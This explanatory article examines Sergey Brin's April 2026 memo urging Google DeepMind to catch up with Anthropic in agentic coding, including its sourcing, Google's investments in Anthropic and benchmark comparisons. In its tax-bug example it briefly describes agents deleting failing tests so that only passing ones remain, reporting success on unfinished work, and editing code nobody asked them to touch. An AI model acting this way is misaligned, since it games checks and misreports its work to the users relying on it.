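# Sergey Brin's April 2026 memo to Google DeepMind on agentic coding

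## Google and Anthropic in AI coding before April 2026

In April 2026, Google co-founder Sergey Brin sent an internal memo telling staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, that they had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution", according to Android Authority, which cited The Information. By then, people in the lab were increasingly convinced that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had better coding tools than Google, according to heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*.

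### Brin and Google DeepMind

Brin sits on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but holds no executive title. He stepped back from daily work in late 2019 and later said he had felt himself "spiraling" afterwards. He started going in again when Google reopened its offices to employees in 2023. *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts this and quotes an interview in which Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, described Brin as "in the weeds, programming" on Google's recent AI projects.

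A memo from Brin carries more weight than his formal position would suggest. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters investigation (Cai, 2026), reports that he influences model training informally and uses his implicit power as a co-founder to steer resources toward the work he favours. According to a profile in The Information, when Brin wants AI chips for a team, a researcher hired or an employee moved to another department, he messages one person, Koray Kavukcuoglu.

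Kavukcuoglu was Google DeepMind's chief technology officer at the time of the memo. Since 2025 he had also been Google's chief AI architect, a post that reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and whose task is to build the company's AI into its products. He moved from London to the headquarters in Mountain View, California, to take it up. Hassabis was still his superior at the lab, and the more famous of the two, with a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. But Hassabis had handed the management of Google's main AI models to his deputies not long after getting them off the ground in 2023, according to two of Cai's sources, and by spring 2026 Kavukcuoglu had overseen their development for about a year. So the person who would have to act on Brin's complaint was mostly Kavukcuoglu. (In August 2026 he took over the whole lab and Hassabis became its chair.)

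Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014 and for years ran it alongside its own research group, Google Brain. After OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT caught Google off guard, the company combined the two into Google DeepMind. Hassabis told Fortune that this was partly because even Google did not have enough computing power for two separate attempts at building the most advanced models. The combined lab makes Gemini, the family of AI models that powers Google's chatbot and a growing number of its other products. Google also sells Gemini to businesses.

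### Coding agents, harnesses and training

The first widely used AI coding tools were autocomplete tools. As a programmer typed, the tool suggested the next line or few lines, which the programmer checked and then accepted or ignored. Chatbots allowed larger requests. A programmer could describe a problem and get back a block of code, but still had to paste it into the project, run it, and return to the chat with any error message.

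A coding agent does that part too. It is an AI model that reads files, writes and runs code, checks the results and continues over many steps with little human help. Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax on orders from one country. The shop's programmer describes the problem to an agent, which finds the code that computes tax, edits it and runs the shop's automated tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error and tries a different edit. The programmer comes back to a finished repair or to faulty code, depending on how good the agent is.

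A language model on its own cannot do any of this, because it only produces text. It needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and runs its loop of actions. The harness sends the model the programmer's request and a description of the available tools. The model then outputs a request for an action, such as opening a certain file. The harness opens the file and sends the contents back to the model, which requests the next action. The loop continues until the model indicates that it has finished or the harness stops it. The harness also controls which actions, such as deleting files or going online, need a human's approval, and what the model keeps in view once a long job has produced more text than it can take in at once.

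Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each combine a harness with the company's own models. A programmer may therefore prefer Claude Code to a Google tool because its model is better, its harness is better, or both.

Models acquire their abilities in stages. In pre-training, a model learns programming languages and general knowledge by predicting the next piece of text across a vast, broad collection of writing and code. Midtraining continues with a smaller, selected body of data, for instance more code of higher quality. In post-training, the model practises on tasks and gets feedback. It might attempt to fix a bug, for example, and training would strengthen the behaviour that led to a fix that passes a set of tests. Pre-training can teach a model what good code looks like, but it learns largely from practice how to persist through a forty-step task and correct a wrong assumption partway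 through.

Google's response was largely about training. In spring 2026 Google DeepMind formed a coding group, the strike team, under the research engineer Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously run pre-training for the lab's models. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* describes the team's focus as long-horizon tasks, meaning work that takes many dependent steps. It gives the example of writing new software from scratch, where the model has to read files and work out what the user wants.

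### From Gemini 3 to Claude Mythos

Five months before the memo, Google seemed to be leading in AI. Gemini 3, which it released in November 2025, appeared to outperform rival models across a range of benchmarks. Alphabet's shares finished 2025 up about 65%, which Lichtenberg attributes to Gemini 3 and a popular image generator. In an interview that Fortune published on 12 February 2026, Hassabis said, "We've really got into our groove".

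On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion from investors, and its figures on Claude Code make the optimism look badly timed. Anthropic (2026) put the product's run-rate revenue, the amount it would earn in a year at its current pace, at over $2.5 billion. Claude Code had been open to the general public only since May 2025. Its run-rate revenue and weekly users had both more than doubled since the start of January, while business subscriptions had quadrupled, and businesses now supplied more than half of its revenue. Anthropic also cited an outside estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits (saved changes to a project) on GitHub, where many of the world's programmers store and share their work, up from 2% a month earlier.

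Claude Code accounted for a bit under a fifth of Anthropic's total run rate of $14 billion. Programming's share of the business was probably larger, since customers can also access the Claude models directly and use them to write code through other tools. On 6 April 2026, two weeks before news of the memo broke, Anthropic (2026) reported a total run rate above $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. More than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February.

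The plainest reason coding mattered to Google is that a tool that does some of the programming is easy to sell. Companies already pay programmers well, and they can tell fairly quickly whether a program works. "Coding is the single easiest way to actually make money", the startup founder Keith Zhai said in The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding*, a Bloomberg story from 21 April 2026. Woo, in *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team*, likewise counts coding among the most lucrative applications of AI. Some people in the industry also hold that a lead in coding turns into a lead in everything else. This more speculative argument comes up again with the memo's talk of a final sprint.

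The evidence on OpenAI's Codex is weaker than on Claude Code. Zhai said that many engineers in Silicon Valley switch between Claude Code and Codex to see which gives the better result, and that Google often isn't considered. He is one founder, and his company makes web agents, so he works among people who try new tools early. Still, his impression fits the rest of the story, in which current and former Google employees described leaders anxious about losing business customers and some of Google's own engineers preferred Claude Code. Cai's sources similarly said that Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November, but that new releases from Anthropic and OpenAI then left Google catching up again.

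On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a preview of Claude Mythos, a model it did not plan to make generally available because the model was too good at breaking into software. It had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes those abilities to the model's general strength in agentic coding and reasoning, and reports that it had the highest scores of any model to that date on a variety of coding tasks. Under the programme of the same name, selected organisations got access to the model for defensive work. Google was one of the launch partners, so its security staff could now look for flaws with a rival's model that scored higher on those coding tests than any model Google had released.

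Mythos changed the estimate of how far ahead Anthropic was, though it can't have taken many customers from Google that month, since hardly anyone could buy it. One person familiar with the meeting told Cai that Brin addressed hundreds of employees at a town hall in April, around the time of the preview, and urged the lab to move faster.

### Google's coding products

Google did not lack coding tools of its own. In April 2026 it had at least six that outside programmers could use:

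- Gemini Code Assist, an assistant that works inside a programmer's usual editor.
- Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. It is the closest in form to Claude Code.
- AI Studio, a website for trying out Gemini models and building applications with them.
- Firebase Studio, a workspace in the browser for building and publishing whole apps.
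- Jules, an agent that takes a task, works on a copy of the project in the background and comes back with proposed changes.
- Antigravity, a platform for directing coding agents, which Google released in November 2025 after a $2.4 billion deal for staff and technology from the startup Windsurf.

In early 2026, a business looking for Google's coding agent could reasonably have chosen Gemini CLI, Jules or Antigravity, while Anthropic offered one obvious choice. A source told Bloomberg that Google DeepMind, Google Cloud, Google Core, Google Labs and Android were all pushing AI coding in different ways. Kathy Korevec, who had overseen Jules, left for OpenAI that April and wrote publicly about "Parallel tools. Overlapping surfaces" and capable teams solving similar problems in slightly different ways. Her account calls for some caution because she had just joined a competitor, but it matches what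 the anonymous employees said.

Having half a dozen coding tools gave Google more chances to find out what customers wanted while companies were still working out how to use such tools. Google's leaders seem to have decided that the drawbacks outweighed this benefit, at least for the tools its own staff used. A Google spokesperson said Kavukcuoglu was working with the main engineering group to bring the internal tools together under Antigravity within weeks. That plan did not cover the products Google sold to customers.

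### Google's investment in Anthropic

Anthropic, the company Google was trying to catch, was also one of Google's largest investments. Data Center Dynamics, citing court documents that The New York Times had seen in 2025, reported that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and had invested more than $3 billion over several rounds. Google had agreed to lend Anthropic another $750 million in convertible debt in September 2025. Under the terms of its investment, Google could own no more than 15% of the company and had no voting rights, board seat or right to send an observer to board meetings.

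Google later invested much more in Anthropic, some of it within days of the news about the memo. On 24 April 2026 it committed $10 billion in cash and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, as Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported. By the time Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, Google had invested about $23 billion, and it bought roughly $10 billion more in shares as part of the listing. Citing the prospectus, Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026) puts Google's final stake at 13.4%, still without voting rights and worth about $147 billion at the offer price.

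Google also earns money by renting Anthropic the specialised AI chips it designs, called TPUs. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement for several gigawatts more TPU capacity, starting in 2027. According to the prospectus, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, an average of nearly $17 billion a year, whether or not it uses everything it pays for. Google Cloud also sells its customers access to Claude and keeps a fee. Anthropic's filing describes Google, Amazon and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

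When a business chose Claude Code over a Google tool in early 2026, Google lost a sale but recovered some of the money in other ways. Alphabet's shareholders could easily accept this, but it did much less for the Google DeepMind staff Brin was writing to, whose job was to build the better model.

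## What the memo says and how its text is known

Nobody has published Brin's memo. Its wording became public through one article, The Information's *Google Creates Strike Team to Improve Coding Models*. That article is paywalled, so most people with an opinion about the memo probably know it from other outlets' summaries. Those summaries quote two sentences from the memo, about 35 words in total. Most of the rest is the reporter's paraphrase, and later writers made some of it up.

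### The report of 20 April 2026

The Information ran the story on Monday 20 April 2026. By 11:07 a.m. New York time, MT Newswires' *Google Assembles Strike Team to Boost AI Coding Models* (2026) had summarised it and added a comment from Google. The website Penchan credits the story to Erin Woo, who covers Google and Alphabet for The Information and later reported on the strike team's reorganisation. VibecodedThis's *Google Formed a Strike Team to Catch Claude Code* misdates the story to 21 April. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic Closes In* (2026), dated 27 April, attributes the news to "a Monday report", which wrongly suggests 27 April because that was also a Monday.

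The Information's article was mainly about the strike team and used the memo as supporting material. Three people with direct knowledge of the situation described the team. It is unclear whether any of them also supplied the memo, or whether Woo had the whole document or only a few lines. No other outlet seems to have obtained a copy. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) appeared the next day and drew on its own sources, who were current and former Google employees. It also reports worry inside Google DeepMind, but gives no more of the memo's text.

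The memo is very probably genuine, because Google commented on the story to journalists that day and didn't dispute the quotations. The exact wording of anything outside the two quoted sentences is doubtful.

### Brin's own words

In the better-known quotation, about the race between AI companies, Brin wrote that "to win the final sprint", Google DeepMind had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and "turn our models into primary developers". Agentic execution means carrying a multistep task through to a working result, rather than answering one question well.

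Outlets disagree about how that sentence ends. Keegan's *Google DeepMind builds “strike team” to catch up to Anthropic models* and Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) end it at "primary developers". The Decoder and TechRadar's *‘We must urgently bridge the gap’* close the quotation marks there too, but The Decoder then adds "of code" and TechRadar adds "of final code".

The most likely explanation is that Woo ended her quotation at "primary developers" and finished the sentence in her own words. TechRadar reproduces several other sentences from her article, so its "of final code" may well be her phrase, which The Decoder then shortened. VibecodedThis puts the phrase inside the quotation marks, attributing it to Brin. That would narrow his request, because "final code" means the code that goes into the product, while his quoted words could also describe models that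 write most of a company's code as drafts for people to rework.

The other quotation is blunter. The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic* quotes Brin as writing that every Gemini engineer "must be forced to use internal agents" for complex tasks with many steps. Other outlets softened this. The Decoder says he "required" the engineers to use agents, and heise online says he urged employees to do so "mandatorily". Both omit "forced", the most revealing word in the sentence, but agree with The Verge about who has to use the agents or for what kind of task.

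"Must be forced" also reads more naturally as an instruction to managers than as a message to the engineers themselves, so Brin may have been writing mainly for people who run teams. But he could have phrased it that way in a quick message to everybody.

Two Chinese outlets report a call for change that the English-language summaries omit. Wallstreetcn quotes Brin as saying that staff "must actively transform to bridge the gap in agent execution". Machine Heart's *Can Google Catch Up?* reports, without quoting him directly, that he "demanded an aggressive shift". An English phrase such as "aggressively pivot" in Woo's article would explain both versions. Such a phrase could be Woo's own lead-in to the quotation, or it could come from another line of the memo.

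It is safer to treat "aggressively pivot" as the reporter's wording, because none of the English-language outlets above attributes such a phrase to Brin. Wallstreetcn's quotation marks don't establish that the words are his. Its English text looks like a translation back from Chinese, and its quotation also includes "of code", which The Decoder leaves outside the quotation marks.

Even careful retellings can alter the memo's wording. Penchan warns readers that the memo is a leak relayed by the media and says multiple outlets have quoted the "final sprint" line consistently, but its own version has "close the gap on" where the other outlets have "bridge the gap in".

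### Whether Brin mentioned Anthropic

The published quotations from the memo don't name Anthropic or Claude, though several headlines suggest they do. TechRadar's has Brin saying that Gemini is behind Claude, "according to leaked memo", and The Verge's has him saying that Google needs to catch up to Anthropic. The quotations in both stories mention no other company.

The comparison seems to have come from other people at Google. McNamee, in *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, attributes it to researchers at Google DeepMind. GMT8 Press' *Google forms dedicated team to enhance code for large models* (2026) does the same, and adds that two of The Information's three sources said a recent Anthropic model had partly prompted Google to form the team. Keegan includes Brin among the leaders who had concluded that Claude was better at coding, but he is summarising the article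 there, not quoting the memo.

Brin very likely shared the researchers' view. A sprint implies competitors, and in April 2026 Anthropic was the obvious one in coding. But he could have had OpenAI in mind, or meant the gap between what Gemini could do and what an autonomous programmer would need to do. He may have named Anthropic in an unpublished part of the memo, but the available evidence doesn't establish that he admitted there to being behind Claude.

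KOCPC's *Founder Sergey Brin personally participated, and Google urgently formed a “commando team”* (2026) reports that Brin sent the memo to "all DeepMind employees" and quotes him as admitting that the company "has fallen behind". No other outlet quotes that admission, which looks like a writer's summary that was later put in quotation marks.

Reports also differ on whether to attribute to Brin the idea that better coding leads to AI takeoff, the point at which AI improves itself. TechRadar quotes The Information's article as saying, in the reporter's voice, that an advanced coding agent, combined with AI that can solve maths problems and run experiments, "could one day automate the work of AI researchers and engineers". Wallstreetcn gives nearly the same sentence but attributes it to Brin, beginning with "He stated".

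The Decoder reports that Brin told employees that stronger coding skills were a step toward self-improving AI, but it doesn't specify that he did so in the memo. The Verge writes only that he "apparently" sees it that way. The memo may contain this argument, but it doesn't appear in any surviving quotation.

### Date, recipients and common errors

The memo's date is unknown. Keegan calls it "a recent memo to DeepMind staff", and no other outlet gives a more exact date. April is a reasonable guess based on the article's date, though Brin could have sent the memo some weeks earlier.

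It is also unknown who received the memo. The Verge describes the recipients as "DeepMind employees", and TechRadar describes them as the company's AI engineers and researchers. Neither description establishes that the whole lab received it, which is one reason to distrust KOCPC's "all". The memo's length is unknown too, so the two sentences could be most of it or only a small part.

The most common factual error is that Brin leads the strike team. VibecodedThis reports that he runs it, and Machine Heart calls him its leader in a headline, although the article correctly names Sebastian Borgeaud. According to McNamee, three sources identified Borgeaud as the leader, while only one described Brin and Kavukcuoglu as directly involved. That could mean attending meetings, finding chips for the team or reading its results.

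EVLN News' *Google's Sergey Brin Sounds Alarm* makes a different mistake by presenting the strike team's existence as something the memo revealed. The Information learned of the team from its sources. Brin may have mentioned the team to staff, but no known fragment of the memo mentions it.

The Information's article on the memo also reported that Google tracked how much its staff used its internal coding tool, Jetski, and that some teams made engineers attend AI training. Readers tend to treat such measures as part of the memo, but Wallstreetcn attributes both facts to two sources and only the demand about internal agents to the memo. The training took place in teams outside Google DeepMind, so a memo to Google DeepMind staff is unlikely to have ordered it. A subheading in Wallstreetcn's article adds that Google counted AI use in performance reviews, but the text below it describes only a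 leaderboard.

### The April town hall

Separately from the memo, Brin spoke to staff in person in April at the town hall where he urged Google DeepMind to move faster. Everything known about that meeting comes from one anonymous person who spoke to Cai. That person and one other also told Cai that Brin had urged key AI staff in recent months to go all in on Gemini.

These remarks are broader than the surviving lines of the memo, since going all in on Gemini covers far more than coding agents. Without a date for the memo, there's no way to tell whether Brin wrote it to follow up on the meeting, called the meeting because of it, or did neither. The "hundreds of employees" in Cai's account refers to the town hall audience, not the memo's recipients.

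### Google's response

In an emailed response, a Google spokesperson told MT Newswires, "We've seen tremendous adoption of our internal coding tools", and gave Antigravity as an example. The spokesperson said that using these tools had been "turbocharging our model and AI tooling development" and added, "we're really focused here. More to come". Android Authority quotes parts of the same statement as one given to The Information, so Google seems to have sent the same text to every outlet that asked.

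The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the memo and didn't respond to the comparison with Anthropic. The statement is about how widely staff use the tools, not how good they are, and it contains no figures.

The spokesperson's claim of "tremendous adoption" also seems to conflict with Brin's demand that engineers "must be forced" to use agents, but both could be accurate. An engineer who accepts autocomplete suggestions counts as an adopter but may still do every difficult job by hand. Brin's demand concerned complex, multistep tasks, and the spokesperson didn't break down use by kind of task. Adoption may also have been high partly because managers were already pressing for it.

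### Comparison with the 2025 note

Brin sent the Gemini staff a similar message 14 months earlier, in February 2025, and its text is much better established. The New York Times reported it first. A day later, The Verge published it in full in *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* and reported that it went to hundreds of people. It was also about a race, this time to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which 9to5Google, quoting Hassabis, defines as a system with human-level cognitive capabilities.

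The 2025 note also covered working habits. Ma (2025) reports in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week* that Brin recommended coming to the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity. Google's general policy required only three days in the office (Fortune, 2025).

| Subject | 2025 note | The memo, as far as it is known |
|---|---|---|
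| The race | "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" | "the final sprint" |
| Google's position | has "all the ingredients to win this race" | must "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" |
| Coding | staff should be the world's "most efficient coders" | models should become "primary developers" |
| Google's own AI | staff should use it more for coding | Gemini engineers "must be forced" to use internal agents for complex tasks |
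| Working hours | about 60 a week | nothing known |
| Office attendance | at least every weekday | nothing known |

Brin may still have cared about hours and attendance, despite the blanks in the last two rows. Woo was writing about coding and would naturally have quoted the lines about it. Brin may have repeated all of his 2025 advice in a paragraph that she left out.

Coding was already a priority in 2025, but the memo changed the role Brin gave to the models. In 2025 he wanted Google's employees to become exceptionally efficient coders "by using our own A.I.", which leaves people as the programmers and AI as their tool. In the memo, the models are the developers, or at least the primary ones.

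His tone about using the tools hardened too. In February 2025 he encouraged staff to use Google's AI more, and by April 2026 he wanted to force Gemini engineers to use it on difficult work. The encouragement may have failed. Agents had also improved a great deal in those 14 months, so a rule that would have wasted engineers' time in early 2025 may have looked sensible by 2026. Both explanations may be partly right, and the two quotations aren't enough to tell.

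Brin may have changed "final race" to "final sprint" because he thought the finish was closer than it had been the year before, or he may just have wanted a new metaphor for the same appeal. In 2025 he told staff that Google had what it needed to win and had to "turbocharge our efforts". In the memo he was more specific, identifying a weakness in the models' ability to carry a long task through to a working result.

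## Agentic execution: the gap Brin named, its size and its causes

Neither published line of the memo explains what Brin meant by "agentic execution", but the term has a fairly clear meaning in AI development. An agent executes a task when it receives a goal and some tools, chooses a series of actions based on the results of earlier ones, and produces something that works without a person supplying the steps. Only the end result counts, so an agent that takes forty sensible actions but produces a program that won't start has failed.

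General intelligence is broader than agentic execution. A model can answer graduate-level physics questions and still forget, an hour into a job, which files it has already changed. Code completion demands much less than agentic execution because a programmer looks at each suggestion within seconds, so mistakes rarely accumulate. One-shot code generation, where a model writes a whole function or small program from a single request, is closer to agentic execution. But the model never runs its code, so it never has to deal with an error message, and the request normally contains all the information it needs. In a real project, most of the necessary information is in files the agent hasn't opened yet.

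### One task from start to finish

For example, an online shop might charge the wrong tax on orders from Norway because it taxes the delivery fee twice.

The agent starts by searching the project for code that deals with tax and finds some in the checkout. If it stops there, it will miss a second copy of the calculation in the code that prints invoices. Reading every file isn't a solution either, because the model can keep only a limited amount of text in view, and on a long job the early findings may drop out.

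Then the agent makes a plan. Suppose it plans to correct the Norwegian tax rate, when the bug is that two functions are each adding the tax. A mistake at this stage probably does the most damage, because all the work that follows, however competent, will address the wrong problem.

Ordinary programming errors happen when the agent edits the code. It might misspell a variable or overlook orders with free delivery. Completion and one-shot generation mostly exercise the skill of writing correct code.

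Next, the agent runs the shop's tests. It can call the tool incorrectly, run the wrong tests or misread the output. If a test of Norwegian invoices fails, the agent has to work out whether its edit broke something or whether the test contains the old, wrong total. A weak agent repeatedly tries almost the same edit, or deletes the test so that only passing tests remain. A better one rechecks its diagnosis, goes back to the code and finds the second function.

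Finally, the agent has to recognise when it has finished. It may report success after fixing the checkout but leaving the invoices wrong, or it may carry on and rewrite code that nobody asked it to touch.

Businesses that build on these models seem to care a great deal about whether a model recovers from errors and finishes its task. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, which introduced its new flagship on 16 April 2026, includes comments from early users. Kay Zhu of Genspark ranked resistance to loops as most important, because a model that loops forever on one query in 18 wastes computing power and blocks users. Sarah Sachs of Notion reported a third as many tool errors as with the previous version, and said the model kept going through tool failures that used to stop it. Anthropic chose these comments to sell the model, so they are weak evidence of its quality, but better evidence of the problems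 customers had before.

### How small differences grow over long tasks

Huxiu's *接连两位大咖出走，谷歌到底出了什么BUG？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Google's troubles, shows why long tasks are hard with a job of 20 essential steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. In general, an agent with success rate *p* per step completes *n* independent steps with probability *p*ⁿ. The same formula gives these results for other rates and for a longer job:

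| Success per step | All of 20 steps | All of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |

The last two rows compare a model that is right 98% of the time on each step with one that is right 99% of the time. Almost nobody would notice the difference on a single step, but the better model's success rate is 15 percentage points higher on 20-step jobs, and it finishes nearly three times as many 100-step jobs.

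An agent can also improve its odds by catching its own mistakes. Suppose it gets 95% of steps right at the first attempt and repairs 80% of its errors before they do any damage. The repairs rescue another 4% of steps, which brings its effective success rate to 99%. Its chance of finishing the 20-step job then rises from 36% to 82% without the agent writing better code. This is why Huxiu argues that an agent product should compete on error recovery, saved progress and ways for a person to take over, rather than on another two points in a benchmark.

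The calculation can be far too pessimistic because it assumes that steps are independent. In real work they aren't, and errors tend to cluster. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in 20, gets every step of it wrong, and performs the other 19 perfectly. It still gets 95% of its steps right, but it finishes 95% of its tasks, not the 36% the formula gives. The formula also treats every step as equally difficult and important, though many jobs contain one hard decision and a lot of routine work.

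The 80% figure for self-repair has the opposite problem, because it assumes that the agent is equally likely to catch any error. An agent that has misread the request will often write tests that repeat the misreading, and those tests will pass. The errors it misses may therefore be the ones that ruin the job. Repairs also take extra steps, each of which can introduce a new error. The percentages are best read as an illustration of how a modest difference in reliability can become a large difference in finished work, not as a forecast for any particular agent.

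### The standard benchmarks in April 2026

Google's best model at the time of the memo was Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February. Anthropic's best public model was Claude Opus 4.6 until Opus 4.7 replaced it on 16 April, four days before The Information published its article. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 was still less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. OpenAI's main model was GPT-5.4.

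| Model | Date in 2026 | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 54.2% | 68.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 53.4% | 65.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 64.3% | 69.4% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April (restricted) | 77.8% | 82% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 57.7% | 75.1% | 92.8% |

These are mostly the companies' own figures. Gemini's scores and Opus 4.6's GPQA score come from Google DeepMind's launch model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), and GPT-5.4's scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. Kaviani reproduces Anthropic's comparison table for Opus 4.7 in *Opus 4.7 is now available in Kiro*, a post about Amazon's coding tool. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the Mythos scores on Terminal-Bench and GPQA.

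SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0 both test agents. In SWE-bench Pro, a model must fix real problems in open-source software. According to *SWE-bench*, a guide to this family of tests, the Pro version has 731 tasks from actively maintained projects, and fixes typically involve several files. Terminal-Bench consists of multistep jobs that a model carries out by typing commands in a terminal. GPQA Diamond is a non-agentic set of graduate-level science questions, which the models in the table answered without tools.

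The comparison with Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased model, fits Brin's complaint well. Gemini was practically level with it on science questions, but 13.5 points behind on Terminal-Bench and 23.6 behind on SWE-bench Pro. Part of that contrast is an artefact of the science test, GPQA. Both models scored about 94%, which left little room for either to pull ahead, so the tie doesn't show they were equally intelligent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, Mythos scored 64.7% with tools and Gemini 51.4%, so Mythos was apparently better at quite a lot besides coding.

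Gemini scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6, Anthropic's publicly available flagship until mid-April, on both agentic coding tests, which doesn't fit the gap Brin named. If he wrote the memo before 16 April, as he may well have, Google could have produced a chart showing Gemini ahead. The Google engineers who preferred Claude Code had presumably formed that opinion by using it.

Opus 4.7 then took a lead of about 10 points on SWE-bench Pro, but only 0.9 on Terminal-Bench. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026), an independent test published the next day, found Google still ahead on GPQA Diamond. It also found Anthropic, Google and OpenAI tied on its overall index, at 57.3, 57.2 and 56.8, with a margin of error of ±1 point. Gemini used 57 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces), against 102 million for Opus 4.7 and 121 million for GPT-5.4. By this measure, Google had a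 first-rate, token-efficient general model in the week its co-founder's alarm became public.

### How the harness changes a score

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, and changing the harness can move the score by more than the gaps in the table. Google DeepMind lists two Terminal-Bench scores for GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. It scored 64.7% in the Terminus-2 harness and 77.3%, or 12.6 points higher, in OpenAI's own Codex harness.

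Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 both ran in Terminus-2, so their Terminal-Bench scores are reasonably comparable, although Anthropic switched off Opus's extended reasoning and Google left Gemini's on. GPT-5.4's 75.1% is less comparable because it very likely ran in the Codex harness. OpenAI lists it alongside a 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which is that model's score in Codex. If GPT-5.4 lost as much as GPT-5.3-Codex did when moved to Terminus-2, it would score below Gemini.

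One way around this is to run every model in the same setup. Zencoder, a company that makes coding agents, did so with SWE-bench Pro and got 52.7% for Opus 4.6, 51.3% for GPT-5.4 and 49.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's staff would have expected that order, but the gaps are tiny and the error ranges of the first and last overlap. Gemini was also slower, averaging over 13 minutes per task against nine and a half for Opus. When Zencoder gave Gemini custom tools, it took two minutes less per task and the cost per task fell from $1.00 to $0.72, improvements that a programmer would notice even though the success rate hardly changed.

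Models may also have seen the answers, since the problems come from public projects. Anthropic says its checks flagged some SWE-bench problems that its models may have memorised, and that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 remained after it removed them. That result compares two Claude models, so it doesn't settle the comparison with Gemini.

### Longer tasks

Most fixes in these benchmarks are short jobs. The gap looks very different on work that takes a person weeks.

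*MirrorCode*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which a model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The model can run the original, read its documentation and look at example tests. It then designs and writes a replacement, which succeeds only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test, including tests the model never sees. For the main ranking, Epoch AI uses 15 medium and large programs in two programming languages and gives each model three attempts per task, each lasting up to seven days. Every model runs in the same simple harness.

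Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9% of MirrorCode and Opus 4.6 solved 33%, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The two models came out two weeks apart, and both score 156 on Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* puts the newer Claude at 157 on the index and 43% on MirrorCode. The first two models are an especially clear example of the gap Brin described, because Opus 4.6 finished nearly four times as many programs as Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same general capability score.

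The formula for independent steps helps explain such a result. If a typical MirrorCode program took 100 steps that all had to succeed, success rates of 33% and 9% would correspond to about 98.9% and 97.6% per step. (The real number of steps is certainly different and varies by program.) Two models with per-step rates that close could easily tie on a test of short bug fixes.

With only 15 programs, however, 9% is between one and two programs and 33% is about five, so the ratio is only rough. The models have probably also seen the original code of many of these programs in training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they did show signs of having memorised, but it couldn't rule out that memory helped. Epoch AI launched the test in June, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so Brin can't have relied on it in his April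 memo.

Brin could have relied on Google's own model card, which since February had included results from GDPval-AA. In this Artificial Analysis test, agents use a web browser and a command line to produce the kind of work professionals do in 44 occupations. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an Elo rating of 1,317, compared with 1,462 for GPT-5.2 and 1,606 for Opus 4.6. Under the usual Elo formula, Opus's 289-point lead over Gemini means it would win about 84% of head-to-head comparisons. Here too, all the models ran in the same harness, so Google couldn't attribute the gap to the software around its model.

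The same card also contains evidence against a general weakness at agentic tasks. Gemini beat Opus 4.6 by 33.5% to 29.8% on APEX-Agents, a test of long professional tasks, and by 69.2% to 59.5% on MCP Atlas, a test of working with many connected tools. It was slightly ahead at searching the web for obscure facts. Google had clearly trained the model to use tools. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems, Gemini scored 2,887 against 2,393 for GPT-5.2, a large lead in one-shot coding.

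The gap was wider on agentic tasks, as Brin's wording implies, but only on some of them. Gemini was excellent at self-contained coding problems and competitive at short repairs. It fell far behind at building a large program by itself and at the office work in GDPval-AA. Anyone looking only at the most quoted coding benchmarks in March 2026 could have concluded that there was no emergency.

### Why Google fell behind

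Almost all the explanations come from anonymous employees, most of whom spoke in the summer of 2026, when Google was widely known to be struggling. People explaining a failure afterwards tend to blame it on someone's wrong choice. The accounts agree to a surprising extent, though that tendency may have shaped them.

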